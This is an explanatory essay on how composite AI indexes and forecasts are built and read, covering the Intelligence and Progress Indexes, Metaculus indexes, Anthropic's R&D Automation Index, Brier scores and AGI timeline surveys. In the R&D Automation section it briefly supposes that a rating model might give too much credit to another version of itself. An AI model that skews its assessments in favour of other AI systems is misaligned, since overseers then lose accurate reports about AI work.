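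The gap widened by nine points in October because the new tests revealed an existing difference or gave it more weight, so the change doesn't show that open models fell further behind that month. Developers of open models may have tuned them to older, public tests. The share of the index based on private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60%, which fits this explanation. But the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and neither has a private test set. Tuning could still explain the gap on Terminal-Bench-Science, because the test is new and developers have had little time to train for it. The scores alone can't show whether tuning or a real weakness in scientific work explains the gap.

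The effort setting a tester chooses can matter as much as the model. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the eight-point gap between Opus 5.5's best result and that of Gemini 4 Argon, the best model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI.

#### One scale for many versions

Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate across the company's tests, so its method is similar to the ECI's.

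In an invented example, a model is 20 points above an old test's difficulty on a scale like the ECI, with a slope of 0.1, so its expected score is 88%. If the testers replace that test with one 20 points harder, the expected score drops to 50%. A plain average would include this as a loss of 38 percentage points on that test. Under the item response method, the drop is explained by the harder test and the model's level stays the same, provided that enough models have taken both tests to establish the difference in difficulty.

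Artificial Analysis sensibly uses the Progress Index for charts over time, such as the falling price of a given level of capability, and keeps the Intelligence Index for ranking current models. The Progress Index still has an arbitrary zero and unit, like every scale of this kind, and its direction depends on which abilities the company tests.

### Metaculus indexes

The forecasting website Metaculus publishes indexes made entirely of forecasts. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) presents them as a way to put a number on questions too vague to forecast directly, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030. An index's creator picks a set of precise questions and gives each a weight, positive if "yes" is good news and negative if it is bad. The index is the weighted average of the forecasts, on a scale from −100 to 100.

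Counting a good answer as 100 and a bad one as −100, this formula fits her description:

index = 100 × (*w*<sub>1</sub>(2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1) + … + *w<sub>n</sub>*(2*p<sub>n</sub>* − 1)) / (|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*w<sub>n</sub>*|)

Here *p* is the forecast probability of "yes". A question at 80% with a positive weight contributes 60 before weighting, as does a question at 20% with a negative weight. An index of 60 therefore means an average probability of 80% for the good answers.

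#### Readiness and diffusion

The AGI readiness index has eight questions. They came from a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, a conference on AI. Participants had to imagine that AGI would arrive in 2030 and choose three questions to put to an oracle about the world just before. They then narrowed the list down and each distributed ten points among the questions. Two tied for first place:

- whether a law would require AI companies to comply with their own safety policies, submit to outside audits and be transparent
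- whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents.

Metaculus was later preparing another question for the index, on a global treaty to share the benefits of AI before 2 January 2030.

By July 2026, Metaculus also had an AI Diffusion Index with 21 questions on how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030. If all questions had equal weight, raising the probability of a good answer on one question from 50% to 100% would raise an eight-question index by 12.5 points but a 21-question index by less than five.

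Neither index gives the probability that AGI will arrive, which Metaculus asks about in separate questions. The readiness index could rise because forecasters expect better laws, even if they also expect AGI later than before. It could reach 100 without the world being ready, if all eight questions had good answers but the new law went unenforced.

#### Three meanings of zero

An index of 0 can describe very different states of knowledge. The table imagines eight equally weighted questions, all with positive weights.

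| Forecasts | Index today | Index once all the answers are known |
|---|---|---|
| All eight at 50%, with unrelated answers | 0 | Between −25 and 25 with a probability of 71% |
| All eight at 50%, with answers that are all good or all bad together | 0 | −100 or 100, equally likely |
| Four certain to be good, four certain to be bad | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows forecasters know nothing about any single answer, and in the third they know everything. The average of the forecasts can't show how far the final value might be from today's, because that depends on how the answers are related. Participants at the workshop tried to choose independent questions, which makes the second row less likely. They also had a rule against wasting an oracle's time on questions whose answers they thought they knew. That rule favours questions near 50%, so an index built from them will tend to start near zero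 whatever state the world is in.

Hickman says the weights may come from a calculation of how informative each answer would be, or may be "completely 'vibes-based'", and she hopes readers will disagree with them. When the questions and weights are published, readers who disagree can recompute the index with different weights and see whether its direction changes.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

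Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more like a record of office work than a test. Its best-known result, published in September 2026, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. This figure is a share of activity, and it doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds at the work it leads, how hard that work is, or how likely Claude is to lead all of it one day.

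The 26% share could come about in different ways. Suppose researchers used to lead 100 projects and now hand 26 of them to Claude. Claude's share is 26%, and people lead about a quarter fewer projects than before. If researchers instead still lead all 100 and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have had time for, its share is again 26% (35 out of 135), but it hasn't taken over any of the researchers' projects.

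The share also gives little idea of the speed-up. If Claude did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would be done at most 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). METR estimates a speed-up of nearly two times for Anthropic's progress, which is well above that. The two figures are compatible because AI can also speed up the work that people lead, and other causes contribute to METR's figure.

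Anthropic used its own models to rate whether people or AI led the work. If AI actually led 20% of the work, and the model mislabeled 10% of cases in each direction, the measured share would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show how ordinary mistakes can inflate a small share, because there is more human-led work to mislabel than AI-led work. A model might also give too much credit to another version of itself. If people rated a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, Anthropic could estimate both kinds of error and correct for them.

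### What to check before using a composite

The opening section gave four readings of "60". Composite indices add several more, and under each of these the number can change while the AI systems stay the same.

| Index | Meaning of 60 | What could raise it to 65 with no change in any AI system |
|---|---|---|
| AGI score | 60% of the marks available in ten domains | A more lenient grader or different weights |
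| Intelligence Index | A weighted average of 60 on one version's tests | New tests or a higher effort setting |
| Metaculus readiness index | An average probability of 80% for good answers | Forecasters who change their minds |
| R&D Automation Index | AI leads 60% of the work | A different rater or a new way of counting projects |

A reader should first check the inputs and weights, and try different weights if the publisher gives the separate scores. If the ranking stays the same under any reasonable weights, the weights don't matter much. The reader should then check what the fixed points on the scale represent. An AGI score of 100% stands for a highly proficient, well-educated adult, while 100 on the Intelligence Index has no human counterpart. Two values are comparable only if the version and settings match.

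It is especially important to check whether any input is a forecast. An "AGI countdown" might give half its weight to the AGI score and half to the probability of AGI by 2030. With a score of 57% and a probability of 30%, it would stand at 43.5. If better models raised the score by ten points while a new treaty slowed development and lowered the probability by ten points, the countdown would not move, even though both inputs had changed a lot. It would also count some evidence twice, because forecasters look at the test scores before they choose a probability.

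Within one version, a composite of test results has two advantages over any single test. First, chance errors partly cancel. If each input to version 5 of the Intelligence Index had an independent error of three points, the weighted average would have an error of about one point. Second, a developer gains less from tuning a model to one benchmark if it has only 10% of the weight. An index of this kind is a good starting point for someone who needs a shortlist of models for mixed office work and will then test them on the actual job.

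## How forecasters ask for each quantity and check it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often forecast too vaguely to be held to account. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes Tetlock's remedy, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work for a forecast of human extinction, so Tetlock's latest project also covers smaller AI-caused disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people. People could observe these disasters and might learn something from them about the larger risks.

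Once forecasters have a measure, they can predict its level on a set date, the probability that something happens by a set date, or the date by which that probability reaches a set value, usually 50%. Metaculus has questions of all three kinds. The three answers in the table come from Metaculus, the second from June 2026 and the other two from 26 October.

| What the forecaster supplies | Question | Answer |
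|---|---|---|
| A level | Highest score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027 | 96.5 (94.4 to 98.3) |
| A probability | Will an AI system beat a team of professional forecasters in a tournament before 2030? | 98% |
| A date | When will a developer announce the first general AI system? | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036) |

The ranges in brackets cover the middle 50% of the probability, so the date forecast gives a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028, a 50% chance by November 2030 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

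### Errors in forecasts of a level

The error in a level forecast is the forecast minus the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
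| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

Ignoring the signs, the forecasters were wrong by 10 points on average, while a prediction of no change would have been wrong by 30. With the signs, their average error is −6.6 points, which means they tended to expect too little progress.

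For a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as revenue or a time horizon, a ratio describes the error better. The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, or 1.9 times as much. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which Epoch AI thinks should have been about $6.4 billion. With the 3.4-fold growth they expected, the corrected figure would have led to a forecast of $22 billion, too low by a factor of 1.4. The outdated figure therefore explains about half of the error, measured in doublings.

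### The Brier score, and what one outcome can show

A probability has no error in this sense, because the event either happens or doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 if they say 60%, but a worse score of 0.40 if they say 100%.

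Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes heavily. Its baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log<sub>2</sub> *q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that domain experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) 2.3%.

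| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score (lower is better) | Baseline score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −444 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | −254 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

Both groups scored badly, but an event with a probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 cases. The result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. Assuming one of the two numbers is right, a reader who had trusted them equally should now be 79% confident in the experts'. If the forecasts had been 60% and 40%, that reader's confidence in the higher one would have risen only from 50% to 60%. A single outcome is therefore very weak evidence about middling probabilities, which are common in AI forecasting.

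The median forecaster in the 2025 survey gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical and biological weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three rises happened. Epoch AI says that forecasters underestimated the risk from weapons. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But if the probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, there would still have been a 12% chance of all three happening. The events weren't independent, because one company makes all three decisions.

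The same problem affects larger scorecards. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, expecting within six months what took between six and 18. The comparison is good evidence about those 18 months but weaker evidence about who will be right next, because one period of fast progress settles dozens of questions in the same direction.

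Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, which is what a forecaster would get by always giving a 68% probability to the outcome that occurs. With the same skill, GPT-4.5 would score better on easier questions. The baseline scores of Metaculus's forecasting bots fell from one quarter to the next, which Metaculus attributed to more uncertain questions. Metaculus also publishes peer scores, which largely avoid this problem by comparing forecasters on the same questions.

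### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round of 20 April to 11 May, in which the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

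On 8 May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, this result had already passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two. The chart Naam reproduces shows about four hours for the same model, which would exceed all three forecasts. To grow from 1.5 hours to the experts' median of 3.4 by December, the horizon would have had to double about every seven months. If it instead doubles every four months from METR's May figure, it will reach 12 hours by the end of the year, 3.5 times the experts' median.

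The panel also predicted when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' two answers imply that the horizon doubles every seven months during 2026 and then takes two and a half to more than three years to double again. Some experts may expect progress to slow that sharply. They may also think differently about dates than about levels, in which case asking for only one could mislead.

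The institute's threshold for AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

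Headlines that give only "2050" drop the condition. Multiplying by 80% restores it approximately, since the medians come from separate questions.

| By | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after the headline date.

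### When a higher level should change a date

The panel had not previously given a year for AGI, and the survey closed three days after METR's announcement, so we can't tell from the 2050 date how experts reacted to the new record. But an expert could reasonably have kept a 2050 forecast after seeing the record.

Suppose the time horizon is doubling every four months and turns out to be twice as long as a forecaster expected. If this was a one-off jump, progress is four months ahead of schedule, and a forecast date of 2050, 24 years away, hardly changes. If the pace has permanently doubled, and the forecaster's date depended entirely on that pace, the wait falls from 24 years to 12 and the date moves to 2038. If the forecaster thinks the real obstacle is something software tests don't measure, such as professional judgement in every occupation, the date needn't move.

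The eight-hour forecast is different because it concerns the same quantity as the 3-hour-6-minute figure. Going from that figure to eight hours takes only 1.4 doublings. Even if each doubling takes seven months, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027, so experts who still say 2030 need a reason to expect a severe slowdown.

Only the surprising part of a result should change a forecast. After METR's October assessment of Anthropic, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but argues that they should have made it months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. A forecaster who had believed those descriptions would have learned less from METR's report.

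A result can also affect forecasts for near and distant dates differently. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster lowered the probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2028, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. The same results made the existing fast trend look more dependable, which is a reason to raise the probability for 2033. The forecaster found that argument reasonable but thought the case for lowering the 2033 probability was stronger.

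Accuracy in predicting capability levels doesn't establish who is right about dates. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can have a late date without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the remaining distance. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

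A survey can test that belief by asking forecasters in advance how a result would change their predictions. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted future progress and its effects on society, conditional on several hypothetical test results. If a forecaster predicts the same date for a weak result and a strong one, they don't consider that test evidence about the date.

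### Percentages that are not probabilities

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. These percentages are predicted scores, not probabilities, and an expert who answers 14% could be very sure or very unsure of it.

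By the time the institute published the results, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, so the forecast for 2030 had already come true. The institute concluded that experts substantially underestimate progress. A reader replied that the set has only 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. If its true success rate were 20%, it would still solve five or more of 15 about 16% of the time. The forecast of the highest score was clearly too low, but the 19-point error is only a rough measure of how far experts misjudged ability.

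The panel's first report contained a different mix-up. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that this is like treating a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

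The probability that the panel will choose "rapid" can equal the expected share of panelists who choose it. If an expert thinks the panel will be unanimous and gives a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid", the expected share is also 23%. But if that expert reported the most likely share instead, the answer would be 0%. An expert who is certain that opinion will split 23 to 77 would also say 23%. One of the report's authors defended the question, arguing that forecasters can be rewarded for predicting a share even when no objective test exists.

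A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the question about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

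An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks, and a gap of 69 years suggests the wording made researchers imagine different things. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a member of the institute replied that people can reasonably dispute whether doing every task is equivalent to doing every occupation. For example, someone may think a job involves responsibility or coordination that no list of tasks includes.

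AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and showing the middle half of individual answers. In an invented example, if the task question gives 60% by 2060 and the occupation question gives 24%, the average is 42%. Combining the questions treats the effect of wording as part of the uncertainty, which is more honest than quoting only the earlier date, but it doesn't show which threshold researchers had in mind.

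The institute's 2026 panel used a third wording, which excludes work that is mainly physical, allows some failed tasks and permits a higher cost than that of people. This threshold should be easier to reach than "every task", yet the panel's date of 2050, or about 2057 without the condition, is later than 2047. Differences between the respondents or in how they read the questions must have outweighed the easier threshold.

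Wording can matter even more for very small probabilities. In an earlier survey by the institute, cited in the critique of the panel, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

### Metaculus' two AGI questions

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has a fairly low threshold. In the early wording, from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system must do four things:

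- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reasoning
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play.

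According to a copy on another forecasting site, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio against judges who ask difficult questions. The system must also assemble a model car, answer questions across many subjects and solve programming problems. Assembling the car takes a robot, which the institute's definition of AGI doesn't require. But Metaculus requires only one demonstration, while the institute's threshold covers every non-physical occupation. The 20-year gap between their dates is therefore partly due to their different thresholds.

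The medians have moved both earlier and later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a weak-AGI median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. The question was still open after that month ended. The March 2026 value in the table comes from a page saved by Longterm Wiki.

| Date of forecast | First weakly general AI | First general AI |
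|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the forecast date for weak AGI moved 20 months later. Because 18 months had passed, the expected wait grew only from 22 months to 24. By October it had dropped to ten months. The expected wait for general AI fell from more than six and a half years in June to four years in October.

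The October range for weak AGI starts on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast, so forecasters gave a probability of at least 25% that a qualifying system already existed. The rules allow this because the answer is the date on which a developer first described the system in public, even if judges accept it only later. The forecast is therefore partly a judgement about the present, and better testing could change it without any progress in AI.

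Medians from separate questions also don't combine into a consistent timeline. The median Metaculus forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI is 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, and adding two medians generally doesn't give the median of the total.

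### A percentage of predicted pace

The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario by expressing the pace of real events as a percentage of the scenario's pace. At 100%, events are on schedule, and at 50%, they take twice as long. This percentage has none of the four meanings in the opening section.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the scenario's prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, which is 88% of the predicted score but only 19% of the predicted gain (2.5 points out of 13). If the predicted rise was steady, progress was 19% as fast as predicted.

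These percentages confuse even people who work with them. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that a figure of 17% for AI's speed-up of software research does not mean the speed-up is 17% of what was predicted. The grader then describes the pace as "17% slower than we predicted", which would be 83% of the predicted pace.

Across all its measures, the project put the pace at about 65% in early 2026. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally instead gave a median of 84%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. It also dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress accelerated.

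To turn a pace into a date, divide the scenario's waiting time by the pace:

date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The project estimates that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both estimates are consistent with the scenario's own date of about December 2026, 20 months after publication in April 2025. The last column applies the formula to the end of the takeoff, the period between automated coding and superintelligence, which ends in the scenario at the end of 2027.

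| Pace | Automated coder | End of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | December 2026 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | February 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | June 2027 | December 2028 |
| 60% | January 2028 | November 2029 |

The same 75% pace delays the first milestone by about seven months and the second by 11, because the delay grows with the time left to reach a milestone. The calculation also assumes that the pace stays constant. Using its earlier figure of 65%, the project calculated that takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

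A pace of 75% means that progress has been 75% as fast as the scenario predicted, not that the scenario has a 75% chance of coming true or that 75% of its predictions were right. The figure depends on the scenario used, and the same progress would be a pace of 165% against a hypothetical scenario in which an automated coder arrives in December 2028. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that AI 2027's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.
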